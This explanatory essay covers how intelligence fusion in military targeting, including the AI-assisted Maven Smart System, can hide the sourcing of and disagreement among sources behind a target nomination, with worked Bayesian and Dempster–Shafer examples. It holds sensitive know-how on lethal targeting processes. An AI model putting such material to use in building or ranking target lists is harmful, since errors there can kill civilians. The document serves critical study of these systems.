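# How Intelligence Fusion Obscures the Sources Behind a Target Nomination

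## How separate intelligence reports become one target nomination

A target nomination is a proposal, with supporting intelligence, to approve a named person, object or place for attack. The intelligence usually comes from several kinds of source: an intercepted phone call, a satellite photograph, something an informant told a case officer and, increasingly, the output of a computer model. Before anyone can act on it, it has to become one statement, for example that a certain building is an ammunition depot. Combining inputs from several sources into one estimate is called fusion, and an analyst, a formula or a trained model can do it.

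The fused statement is much shorter than the reports behind it. It goes to the approving officer, the commander or delegate who authorises attacks on nominated targets. From the statement alone, that officer may be unable to tell whether the case rests on a photograph or an informant, whether a call took place last night or last year, or whether the informant and the caller were repeating the same rumour.

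### What each kind of source can show

Signals intelligence comes from intercepting electronic signals, including calls, messages, radio traffic and the emissions of radars and weapons. An intercept can place a transmitter in a certain area at a certain time and show which devices are in contact. If the content is readable, it also gives the speakers' own words, but it does not show who is holding the phone. Speakers also lie, joke, use code words and pass on hearsay, and translation adds the translator's own judgement. A lack of signals proves little, because a careful group avoids transmitting.

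Imagery from satellites, aircraft and drones is good evidence of where something was and usually of when. Comparing pictures from different dates can reveal a new fence or a widened gate. But an ordinary overhead photograph doesn't show what is inside a building, and trucks backing up to a warehouse look much the same whether they carry rockets or flour, so analysts have to infer what the building is for.

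Human reporting comes from informants, prisoners and other people with access. An informant can describe the inside of a closed room or what somebody plans to do next week. Human reporting is also the hardest of the three to check. The informant may have seen the crates or only heard about them from a cousin, and may want money or have a grudge against the owner. The account can take weeks to reach an analyst, so the date of information (when someone observed the reported fact) can be much earlier than the date on the report.

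Analysts combine intelligence sources because one can fill gaps in another. An intercept might identify a street, a photograph might show a building on it, and an informant might describe what is inside. Combining sources is most valuable when it provides independent corroboration, meaning support from a second source that does not derive from the first and was not interpreted in light of it. The last condition is easy to break, because an imagery analyst who has already read the informant's report will interpret the photograph differently. To find out whether that happened, someone has to go back to the raw reporting, which is the original intercept, image or human-source report before anyone summarised or scored it.

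### From candidate to approved target

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides American targeting into a six-phase cycle: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of available weapons and other capabilities, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment of the results. Most of the work on the intelligence case happens in the second phase. The Joint Chiefs' *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets out the detailed rules for that phase. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) reported the manual's disclosure that November. Both Joint Chiefs documents predate the US Army's first trials of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, and practice may have changed since.

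American doctrine uses "nomination" both for proposing that analysts develop a target and for proposing that forces engage it. Here, "target nomination" means a proposal to engage a target.

| Step | Who acts | What they work from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination for development | Any combatant command, armed service or agency | Its own information, with images or link diagrams where useful | A database entry and an electronic target folder |
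| Development and review | The joint force's target analysts, then a separate quality check | The growing folder: identity, location, function, significance, sources | A candidate target, or a return to the nominator with reasons |
| Vetting | CIA, Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), National Security Agency (NSA) | The folder, and each agency's own reporting | A vote from each agency |
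| Validation | A legal adviser, then a validation authority, typically the senior operations officer | The target record and votes, the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement | A place on the joint target list or, with conditions, the restricted list |
| Nomination for engagement | Component commands, staff and task forces | The two validated lists | A list of targets for a set period |
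| Approval | The joint force commander or a delegate, usually after a coordination board | A draft list in order of priority | The approved list |

Most of these people share the electronic target folder, a set of web pages and links. Its standard layout has eight categories, and sources are the last of eight items in one of them, the target summary. The folder's heading gives the dates when it was first produced and last updated and, if a reviewer found it still valid, a revalidation date. These dates apply to the folder, while a separate rule has each command set a cut-off date for the underlying intelligence.

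In target vetting, intelligence analysts check whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. Agencies review nine elements, including sourcing, and each agency can concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain. An agency with no expertise or no reporting of its own on the target abstains and states why. If an agency does not submit a vote, the staff must tell the commander or validation authority.

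Agencies vote only within their own discipline. NSA judges whether its intercepts support the description, and NGA judges whether its imagery does. Four concurrences therefore mean that four agencies found the description consistent with their own holdings, not that those holdings are independent of one another. A careful reviewer might raise the question of independence under "sourcing", or DIA might, since it produces fused all-source assessments, but none of the four permitted votes addresses it.

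Vetting is also slow, and commanders can skip it. In their 2016 manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow ten working days for a routine request of about 20 targets, or 48 hours for an expedited one, and advise commanders against skipping it. By 2018 they were describing vetting as optional and warning that requiring it for every target would overload the agencies. They reserve it for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation, or that may have civilian as well as military uses. This is a sensible way to ration scarce analysts, but it means that somebody has to doubt a target before analysts check it, so vetting can miss the most dangerous errors, which are those nobody suspects.

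Targets that appear during operations go through a shorter version of this process, usually within the current 24-hour period. The same general standards apply, but the doctrine allows staff to describe these targets in less detail before a strike.

### Three ways of combining the evidence

None of these steps determines how the evidence is combined. There are broadly three ways to combine it, and each hides different information.

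The oldest method is an analyst's written assessment. The analyst reads the reports, weighs them and writes a paragraph concluding that the building probably stores weapons, perhaps with a level of confidence. An analyst can notice that two reports share the same odd misspelling and look into why. But because the weighing happens in the analyst's head, the paragraph may cite every report without showing which one was decisive, and an analyst asked about it a month later has to reconstruct the reasoning.

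An explicit probability formula records how the evidence was weighed. Someone assigns a number to each piece of evidence, and a fixed rule combines the numbers with a starting probability. Anyone can remove one input and recalculate. But the result depends on numbers a person chose, and the simplest rules treat every input as independent evidence, so they give the same answer whether or not two inputs came from the same informant.

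With a trained model, engineers turn the inputs into numerical features, such as a source score or the output of an image classifier. Training on past cases sets how much each feature counts, often in combination with others, so the same source score may matter a great deal in one case and hardly at all in another. The model returns a score or a label. Information that isn't included in the features has no effect on the result. If the features leave out the age of a report, for example, a report from yesterday and one from three years ago with the same source score are the same input.

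Real cases mix the three. An analyst includes a classifier's detection in a paragraph, the analyst's confidence becomes a number in a formula, and the next analyst receives the result as though it were a source.

### Lineage and influence

Source attribution means knowing which inputs a conclusion rests on. It has two easily confused parts. Lineage is the record of which reports and processing steps fed into a conclusion, and influence is how much a given input changed that conclusion.

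A reviewer can know a nomination's lineage without knowing how much each source influenced it, and vice versa. A folder that lists nine reports by number, with dates and translators, documents lineage well, but it may not show that eight of the nine hardly mattered and that the conclusion would not hold without the ninth. In the opposite case, an engineer can establish that a model's output depended mostly on the "source score" feature, while nobody can find the report that produced the score.

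Lineage and influence also call for different evidence. Tracing lineage depends on whether somebody logged the steps. Measuring influence requires knowing what the conclusion would have been without a given report. A formula can answer that exactly, at least for the numbers entered. A trained model can be run again with an input removed, though the answer may depend on which other inputs are present. An analyst who has read a report cannot redo the assessment as if they had never seen it.

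### What is public about the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to sort drone footage with computer vision. The data-software company Palantir has since developed it into the Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classes it as an AI decision support system. Such systems take in many kinds of data, generate information suited to each user, let users build their own displays, automate some of the steps that follow a decision, share one body of knowledge among many people, and connect directly to older systems. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, without much success. By 2022, the study reports, 20 people there were doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

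Maven has spread quickly since then. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief has credited it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and Poland signed a contract for it in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

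The fullest public description of the inputs concerns the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) draws on a talk by the AI chief Cameron Stanley and lists radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and "other sources". The list does not name human reporting, though Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco include intelligence reports among the inputs to such systems.

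Stanley said that Maven "fuses" all this into a single visualisation tool. Putting a radar signal and a drone image on the same map is fusion in the Pentagon's everyday sense, but it leaves the estimate to the person looking at the map. With a ranked list of targets, part of the weighing is over before anyone reads it. Maven reportedly produces both. Klare writes that in late 2024 the Pentagon merged Claude, Anthropic's language model, into the system. Commanders could then generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could go through damage reports and draw up new lists within minutes.

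It is unclear which language model does this work now. Klare wrote in May that the Pentagon had barred Anthropic and brought in OpenAI and others. In August, *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* (Prior, 2026) reported that a federal judge had permanently blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

Target Workbench, a related Palantir application used by the US Air Force, shows in more detail how a model's output becomes part of the record. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes the application, which Palantir demonstrated in June 2025. Its optional AI tools scan photographs, videos, social media posts and documents for signs of civilians near a proposed target. The user confirms or rejects each detection, and confirmed detections can then be included in the check for civilian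 sites around the target. That check always includes the military's No Strike List of protected places, which can be out of date.

The accounts by Klare and Harper leave out most of the information that source attribution would require. They do not explain how Maven ranks one target above another, or say whether it attaches a probability to a target's identity. They also do not say whether a commander who opens an entry in the list sees the raw reporting, a summary by a language model, or only a label, and they give no error rates. Klare leaves open whether AI had any part in the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the campaign. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who had more direct access to Maven than to any other such system, note that classification limits what they know about current systems.

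According to public figures, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. A routine vetting request allows ten working days for about 20 targets. The pace suggests there was little time to reopen a target folder that looked complete. It does not prove that anyone skipped vetting, because commands keep lists of targets for their war plans, and agencies may have vetted many of these long before.

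### A suspected weapons store

The calculations in later sections use an invented case. Analysts suspect that a building in a town holds a weapons store. Before receiving any specific report about it, they put the probability at 5%, because about one in twenty comparable buildings in the area has turned out to hold one. Three inputs then arrive, each with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.

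| Input | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| An informant reports weapons in the building | 4 |
| An intercepted call appears to refer to weapons there | 6 |
| An image classifier detects activity typical of a weapons store | 5 |

The 4 means that a report from such an informant would be four times as likely if the building held weapons as if it did not. The table leaves out when the informant was last inside, whether the caller heard the story from the informant, and whether anyone would have run the classifier on this building without the first two reports.

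## Turning source reliability grades into numerical weights

The obvious basis for the informant's likelihood ratio of 4 in the invented case is the grade that intelligence officers already attach to human reports. The British Admiralty's intelligence division devised the usual grading system, known as the Admiralty code or the NATO system, during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. An officer gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the claim. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) gives the full definitions, which are shortened in the table.

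| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubts, a history of complete reliability | 1 | Confirmed: other independent sources support it |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, mostly valid information so far | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, consistent with other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubts, valid information in the past | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, agrees with some other information |
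| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubts, valid information in the past | 4 | Doubtfully true: unconfirmed, possible, no other information |
| E | Unreliable: a history of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: other information contradicts it |
| F | Cannot be judged: no basis for a grade | 6 | Cannot be judged: no basis for a grade |

F and 6 are not the worst grades, although they come last in the table. A new informant gets an F, while one with a history of passing on bad information gets an E. The line between 4 and 6 is unclear, since a claim could reasonably get either grade when nobody has any other information about it.

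NATO tells officers to judge the letter, which grades the source's reliability, separately from the number, which grades the information's credibility. Even an excellent source can pass on an absurd story, and three other people may have confirmed what a known liar says.

### How officers use the grades

The code allows 36 combinations, but officers use few of them. In the 1960s Baker, McKendry and Mace collected 695 paired grades from US Army field exercises. Icard reports that 608 of the pairs matched in rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on to F6), including 518 that were B2. Officers never used 21 of the combinations. According to *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975), fewer than half of the reports in the exercises carried both grades.

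The ranks may well match because the source's record is the best available guide to whether a claim is true when an officer knows nothing else about it. Samet argues that the number should therefore follow the letter, and concludes that the independence rule is unsound. Officers may well also choose B2 because it is a safe grade to give. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, call it an "accountability sweet spot" because it expresses trust in a report without sounding overconfident.

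In a follow-up study that Samet describes, officers on an intelligence course also disagreed with the school's answers, about 15% of the time for reliability and 49% of the time for credibility. A flow chart of simple questions, designed to lead students to the right grade, made no difference.

Samet's own experiment tested how officers read grades that someone else has assigned. The participants were 37 Army captains close to finishing their intelligence course, 21 of whom had used the code on the job. In one task, they learned that the enemy would attack one of two camps. Two reports each named a different camp, and the captains had to choose the more likely target from the reports' grades alone. In each of the 100 pairs, one report had the more reliable source and the other had the more credible claim. The captains chose the more credible claim 72% of the time, and 78% when they repeated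 the task two weeks later.

The captains also estimated the probability that a report with a given pair of grades was true. Going from 1 to 5 on credibility lowered the average estimate by 61 percentage points, while going from A to E on reliability lowered it by 28, so one step in credibility mattered about as much as two steps in reliability. The captains largely agreed on the order of the grades but not on the probability each grade implied. Their estimates for "fairly reliable" ranged from 40% to 80%, as did their estimates for "possibly true".

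More recent work complicates the two-to-one figure. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (2025), Kelly, Budescu and colleagues asked 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public to judge grades with no report attached. Asked how accurate the information was likely to be, the analysts rated E1 above A5, as Samet's captains had, but showed no clear preference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. Asked how trustworthy the information was, they favoured the better source in all three comparisons. The relative weight of letter and number therefore depends partly on what people think they are rating.

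Kelly and colleagues also asked each person some questions twice in one sitting, and the answers shifted. Mandel and colleagues had earlier found that people were least consistent when the letter and the number conflicted. Kelly and colleagues no longer found that pattern when they rescored the earlier data with a different measure of error, and they consider the question open.

### From a grade to a feature

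A formula or a trained model needs numbers, so someone has to decide which number a reliability grade of B should become. There is no standard conversion. *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (Gutiérrez, Rampérez and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier research found no formal approach to measuring information quality. It is not publicly known whether the Maven Smart System converts grades to numbers.

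Horizon, a 1990s prototype that helped submarine sonar teams classify contacts, is one documented example of this conversion. According to *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (Mansell, 2013), operators marked their confidence in each source as certain, probable or possible, following Australian Navy usage. The software then discounted the evidence by 0%, 20% or 40% before combining it. In this family of methods, discounting moves that share of the support to "don't know". Users could change the percentages, and the developers were still debating whether "certain" should mean 0% or 5%.

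Discounting can leave the combined result inconclusive. Mansell suggested training operators to rerun the fusion without discounting when this happens. This would produce more definite answers, but it would drop the source grades in close cases, where they are most likely to matter.

The simplest way to convert an Admiralty grade is to score the letters A to E from 5 down to 1, score the numbers 1 to 5 the same way, and average the two scores. Five of the 25 combinations average exactly 3. The last column gives the average probability that Samet's captains assigned to each.

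| Grade | Source and claim | Average score | Captains' estimate that the report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Completely reliable source, improbable claim | 3 | 0.38 |
| B4 | Usually reliable source, doubtful claim | 3 | 0.48 |
| C3 | Fairly reliable source, possible claim | 3 | 0.60 |
| D2 | Not usually reliable source, probable claim | 3 | 0.64 |
| E1 | Unreliable source, confirmed claim | 3 | 0.75 |

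The captains thought an E1 report was about twice as likely to be true as an A5 report, but both average to a 3. The two reports call for different follow-up, and an analyst who sees only the 3 has no reason to do either. An A5 calls for checking both the source and the file, because a source with a perfect record has contradicted everything else on file and one of them must be wrong. Israeli intelligence faced something like a wrong file in 1973, when it disregarded human sources who warned that Egypt planned to attack. An E1 calls for checking the confirming reports, because the unreliable source adds little to them.

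Averaging also faces a theoretical objection. The essay *From Unreliable Sources* treats credibility as a prior probability (how likely the claim was given everything the analyst already knew) and reliability as a likelihood (how probable the source's report would be if the claim were true). Bayes' rule multiplies the two and then divides by how likely the report was in any case, and averaging does neither. Icard proposes a different fix, in which credibility sets the starting score and the source's reliability moves it up or down.

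A designer can avoid this loss by keeping the letter and the number as two separate features, which takes almost no extra effort. However, OpenCTI's *Reliability and Confidence*, a documentation page for software that manages reports of cyber threats, describes using both scales as an advanced practice and a simple confidence level as enough for most teams.

Scoring the letters 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 also assumes that the gap between A and B is the same as the gap between D and E. Average opinion fits this assumption fairly well. When Samet's captains saw only the letter, their mean estimate fell from 0.86 for A to 0.18 for E in roughly even steps. Meeland and Rhyne had earlier asked for relative confidence instead of probability, and found that each step down the credibility scale cut confidence by about the same proportion, not the same amount. Both studies measured opinions about what the words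 mean, and neither checked how often A sources turn out to be right. The equal-step assumption causes more distortion when the two scales are combined, because a simple average gives one step in the letter the same weight as one step in the number, and Samet's captains did not.

Samet left F and 6 out of the probability tasks because no number could represent them, but a model that requires a number in every field still needs a value for each. If a designer scores F as 0, an untested informant ranks below a proven liar. If the designer uses the middle of the scale, the informant is treated as a C, which implies a history of valid information that doesn't exist. Using the average of past data can place the informant even higher. Where most grades are B2, as in the Army exercises, the average is closer to B than to C. Horizon had a default of this kind, which counted a source as "probable"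 unless an operator chose otherwise.

People make a similar mistake. Samet asked the captains to guess the missing credibility number for a report whose source was graded F. Those who thought the two scales were linked considered a 5 more than twice as likely as a 1, although an F is not a negative judgment of the source. A model can avoid this mistake if its designers add a separate yes-or-no feature for "no grade". Training can then estimate what ungraded reports have been worth in the past.

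The written remarks that come with a grade are harder to preserve. Suppose the officer who met the informant in the invented case graded the report C3 and added that the informant cleans the building every week but has never been inside the locked room, and is in a dispute with the owner over unpaid wages. Without access to the room, the informant can only be guessing about the weapons or repeating what someone else said. The dispute gives the informant a motive to lie about this owner, but it would not matter in a report about someone else's building. The model receives only a 3, without either remark.

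A report's weight can drop sharply when the source got the information second-hand. *From Unreliable Sources* gives the example of a go-between who preserves 90% of what they hear and passes on a story that was 50% reliable. The report is then 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, reliable. An officer who grades only the go-between would rate it at 90%, twice the correct figure.

Irwin and Mandel object to all-purpose grading on similar grounds. They argue that it masks subjective judgement when it should guide it, and they want flexible guidelines suited to the context. British practice keeps some of the context in writing. According to the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, each confidence rating has a supporting statement that explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from and how it affects the assessment. American rules also call for written descriptions of sources.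 A language model could read such text directly, which would avoid this particular loss, provided it is given the text as well as the grade.

### One weight for a whole channel

Some models have no grade for the individual source, only a feature for the type of reporting, such as "human report present". Training then gives a single weight to all reporting of that type.

Suppose the likelihood ratio of 4 in the invented case came from past reports by two informants, P and Q. Each had reported on 50 buildings that held weapons and 50 that did not. P was good at telling the two kinds apart, but Q reported weapons equally often in both.

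| | Reported weapons where there were some | Reported weapons where there were none | Likelihood ratio | Probability after one report, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informant P | 40 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 10 | 34% |
| Informant Q | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 | 5% |
| Whole channel | 48 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 4 | 17% |

The channel's weight accurately summarizes the past data but is wrong for both informants. If P reported the weapons, the model gives the report too little weight. If Q did, the report is worthless, yet it still raises the probability from 5% to 17%. An engineer who measures the channel's influence will correctly find that human reporting more than tripled the estimate, but won't learn that the report came from Q.

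The weight can also go out of date without anyone noticing. If P leaves town and Q stays, every new human report has a true likelihood ratio of 1, but the model keeps using 4 until somebody retrains it. The same can happen with intercepts if a skilled translator leaves, or with images if the classifier moves from desert to city.

Adding the Admiralty reliability letter as a feature would help if officers had noticed the difference between sources P and Q and graded them accordingly, but not if both were graded B, as most sources seem to be.

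### Weights fitted to track records

Much of this evidence can also count against the human grades. If three-quarters of reports are B2, and officers cannot agree on whether "fairly reliable" means 40% or 80%, then a conversion that distorts the grades may not lose much information. On this view, it would be better to stop asking officers to grade sources in words and calculate the weights from how often each source has been right. Weights are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the reports given a 70% chance of being true are true.

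This is an old and strong argument. Brown and Shuford (1973), in *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence*, pointed out that numerical probabilities can be scored afterwards and focus attention on events someone can confirm. Samet recommended replacing the two grades with a single probability that the report is true, based on all available information. He also wanted a running record of each frequently used source, perhaps with separate figures for different kinds of information, since a source who is reliable on troop movements may be unreliable on weapons.

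Better calibration alone would not restore source attribution. Samet's captains gave an average of 0.48 both to B4 (a usually reliable source with a doubtful claim) and to D3 (a source that is not usually reliable with a possible claim). Even if 0.48 were right in both cases, a reviewer would need the original grades to know whether the doubt was mainly about the source or the claim. Samet's plan meets this need only if the source's record stays attached to the report.

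The larger difficulty is getting the data. Someone has to link each report to a stable identity for its source, and the report's claim has to be specific enough to turn out true or false. A claim of "suspicious activity near the market" is so vague that it will never be counted as wrong. Someone then has to find out what was really there without relying on the same source.

Estimating a source's reliability also takes enough checked reports. If 8 of a source's 10 checked reports were true, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 49% to 94%, which covers the captains' average readings of A, B and C. With 80 out of 100, it narrows to between 71% and 87%, but few informants file a hundred reports that anyone can check. *From Unreliable Sources* makes the same point about small samples and adds that an adversary can exploit track records by feeding analysts true but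 trivial reports before one damaging lie. Statisticians can partly correct for small samples by starting a new source at the channel's average and moving towards the source's own record as cases accumulate, but this doesn't prevent that kind of deception.

A hit rate also can't be used as a likelihood ratio, because the ratio it implies depends on how common weapons are in the area. Suppose 80% of a source's reports of weapons prove true. In a district where 80% of buildings hold weapons, those reports add nothing, and the likelihood ratio is 1. In a district where only 5% do, the same hit rate implies a likelihood ratio of 76. If the informant in the invented case has a ratio of 4, only about 17% of such reports will prove true in the second district, and an officer keeping a simple tally would probably grade the informant as unreliable. To calculate the ratio, someone needs to know how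 often the source reports weapons in buildings that have none, which requires checking ordinary buildings too.

Militaries rarely have reason to do that. They mostly learn what was inside the buildings they searched or struck, and they chose those buildings because they believed the reports about them. A false report that nobody acted on never counts against its source. After an airstrike there may be little left to inspect, and the easiest record to use as the outcome is the assessment that justified the strike. A model trained on that record would learn which sources analysts had believed, whether or not those sources were right. The problem extends to finished intelligence. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, examines three ways that intelligence services judge their analysis, including accuracy, and finds none of them perfect.

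## How Bayesian and Dempster–Shafer combination can hide disagreement between sources

Even when every source has a well-calibrated weight, the usual methods combine the weights into one score. Sources that agree can produce the same score as sources that contradict each other.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let H be the hypothesis that a building holds weapons and E a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives the probability of H in light of E:

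P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

The same rule holds for not-H. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E) and leaves the odds form:

P(H | E) ÷ P(not-H | E) = [P(H) ÷ P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not-H)]

The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. With several inputs, the ratios multiply as long as the inputs are conditionally independent. Conditional independence means that if a building holds weapons, one source's report doesn't change the probability of another's, and the same is true if it doesn't hold weapons. The calculations here assume this, although an informant and a caller whose reports came from the same rumour would violate it.

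In the weapons-store example, the starting probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The ratios of 4, 6 and 5 multiply to 120, so the new odds are 120 to 19, or a probability of about 86%.

Another building in the same town also starts at 5%. An informant with an excellent record reports weapons there, with a likelihood ratio of 40. A clear intercepted call names the building, with a ratio of 30. But the image classifier detects the daily routine of a working bakery, which is ten times as likely if the building is not a weapons store, so its ratio is 0.1. Multiplying 40, 30 and 0.1 also gives 120, and the score is again 86%.

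The two buildings need different follow-up. Three moderately strong sources agree about the undisputed building, and a fourth would help. At the disputed building, someone should find out why two strong sources conflict with the imagery. The weapons might be next door, in which case the informant and the caller are both right but the nominated building is the wrong target.

Conflict can also cancel out among many ordinary sources. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) gives the formula for any number of equally good sources, some reporting that a hypothesis is true and others that it is false. Suppose each source reports weapons 80% of the time when there are some and 20% when there are none. Each report of weapons multiplies the odds by 4 and each denial divides them by 4, so only the difference between the two counts matters. Three reports of weapons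 and no denials raise the probability from 5% to 77%, and so do twelve reports and nine denials.

If the ratios are correct, 77% is the right answer both times. But the ratios are estimates, often poor ones, and disagreement is evidence about how good they are. If the sources were as accurate as assumed, a split of exactly twelve to nine would occur about 1% of the time at a building with weapons, and far less often at one without. Such a split is a reason to doubt the 80% and the 20%. A low P(E), the probability of getting this evidence at all, would prompt this doubt, but the odds form cancels P(E).

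A formula can instead treat each source's reliability as unknown. In another of Haenni and Hartmann's models, a source is either reliable and always right, or unreliable and reporting at random. Suppose that two sources each have an 80% chance of being reliable, that an unreliable source is right half the time, and that the probability of weapons starts at 50%. The chance that each source is reliable rises to 88% if they agree and falls to 44% if they disagree. Disagreement therefore changes the reliability estimates, but it leaves the probability of weapons at 50%, the same as if neither source had reported anything.

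### Mass functions and the conflict term

Dempster–Shafer theory can represent the difference between balanced evidence and no evidence. It began with the statistician Arthur Dempster's work in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer, who named Dempster's rule of combination, developed it in a 1976 book. Gutiérrez and colleagues list it among the widely used fusion techniques in image processing, and the submarine sonar prototype Horizon is based on it.

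In Dempster–Shafer theory, each source has a mass function, which divides a total of 1 among sets of hypotheses. Mass on the set {weapons, no weapons} means "don't know", because it supports neither answer over the other. The belief in a hypothesis is the mass that specifically supports it. Its plausibility is all the mass that does not contradict it, including "don't know".

Suppose the masses from the informant's report are 0.6 for weapons and 0.4 for "don't know", while those from the imagery are 0.5 for no weapons and 0.5 for "don't know". Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other, then assigns each product to the set of outcomes that both masses cover.

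| | Imagery: no weapons (0.5) | Imagery: don't know (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Informant: weapons (0.6)** | Nothing in common: 0.30 | Weapons: 0.30 |
| **Informant: don't know (0.4)** | No weapons: 0.20 | Don't know: 0.20 |

"Weapons" and "no weapons" have nothing in common, so the 0.30 in the top left corner fits no possible state of the building. The total of all such products is the conflict term, K. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest until they add to 1, a step called normalisation:

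m(A) = [sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs whose overlap is A] ÷ (1 − K)

Here K is 0.30, and dividing the other products by 0.70 gives 0.43 for weapons, 0.29 for no weapons and 0.29 for "don't know". The belief in weapons is 0.43 and the plausibility is 0.71. A single cautious source could have given the same three masses with no conflict. The rule requires calculating K but leaves it out of the result.

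### Zadeh's counterexample

Lotfi Zadeh used a medical example to criticise Dempster–Shafer theory in a 1984 review of Shafer's book. *Zadeh Example*, a documentation page for the statistical software R, works through it. Two doctors examine the same patient. Doctor A gives a probability of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Doctor B gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour.

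| Doctor A | Doctor B | Product | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | Concussion | 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 | No |
| Meningitis | Tumour | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 | No |
| Tumour | Concussion | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 | No |
| Tumour | Tumour | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | Yes |

The three incompatible products add up to a K of 0.9999. Dividing the remaining 0.0001 by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001, gives 1. According to the combined result, the patient certainly has a brain tumour, even though both doctors considered one very unlikely.

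If one source is 99% sure that a building is a bakery, another is 99% sure that it is a clinic, and each assigns the remaining 1% to a weapons store, the fused result is a weapons store with a score of 100%.

*General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) points out that the result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If the doctors had been 90% sure of their own diagnoses instead of 99%, the tumour would still get all the belief. The tumour gets the same score when the doctors almost completely disagree as it would if they almost completely agreed, with each giving the tumour 0.99 and their own alternative 0.01. In the second case, K is only 0.02.

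Bayes' rule gives the same result as Dempster–Shafer theory, a certain diagnosis of a tumour, if the three illnesses start out equally likely and the doctors' numbers are used as likelihoods.

Later evidence can't easily correct the mistake. Suppose a third doctor also gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour. The first combination left meningitis with no mass, and zero times 0.99 is still zero, so the tumour stays at 100%. *An Introduction to the DSm Theory* criticises Dempster's rule for failing to respond to new sources after high conflict. Haenni and Hartmann note that, similarly, no number of reports can change a Bayesian prior probability of 0 or 1.

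If the third doctor rules out a tumour completely, K is 1 and the rule divides zero by zero. Dezert and Smarandache, in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, build a class of examples from such total contradictions. *Target Type Tracking with PCR5 and Dempster's rules* warns that even when K is only close to 1, dividing by a very small number can turn rounding errors into unstable results. In R Project's printout of Zadeh's example, the plausibility ratio for the tumour is about minus nine trillion, when it should be infinite.

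### Whether the example is fair

Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the inputs. Destercke and Dubois, in *Idempotent merging of Belief Functions*, and Pichon (2024), in *Reliability and Dependence in the Combination of Evidence*, write that the rule is justified only for sources that are independent and reliable. If both doctors are completely reliable, then Doctor A has ruled out concussion and Doctor B has ruled out meningitis, so a tumour is the only possibility left. On this view, the mistake was to treat two doctors who contradict each other as completely reliable.

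One way to test this defence is Shafer's reliability discounting, which moves a share of each source's mass to "don't know". The table shows Zadeh's example with the same discount for both doctors.

| Discount for each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Don't know | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.9999 |
| 0.01% | 33% | 33% | 34% | 0% | 0.9997 |
| 1% | 49% | 49% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.98 |
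| 20% | 44% | 44% | 0.9% | 11% | 0.64 |
| 40% | 37% | 37% | 0.8% | 25% | 0.36 |

The defence holds easily, because even a one-in-ten-thousand chance that each doctor is unreliable removes two-thirds of the belief in a tumour, and no intelligence source is that reliable. Mansell gives Zadeh's objection as one reason Horizon automatically discounts its inputs. Horizon's default discount of 20% would reduce belief in the tumour to less than 1%, and a 5% discount would reduce it to about 1%. But two conflicting sources marked "certain", with no discount, would reproduce Zadeh's result in full.

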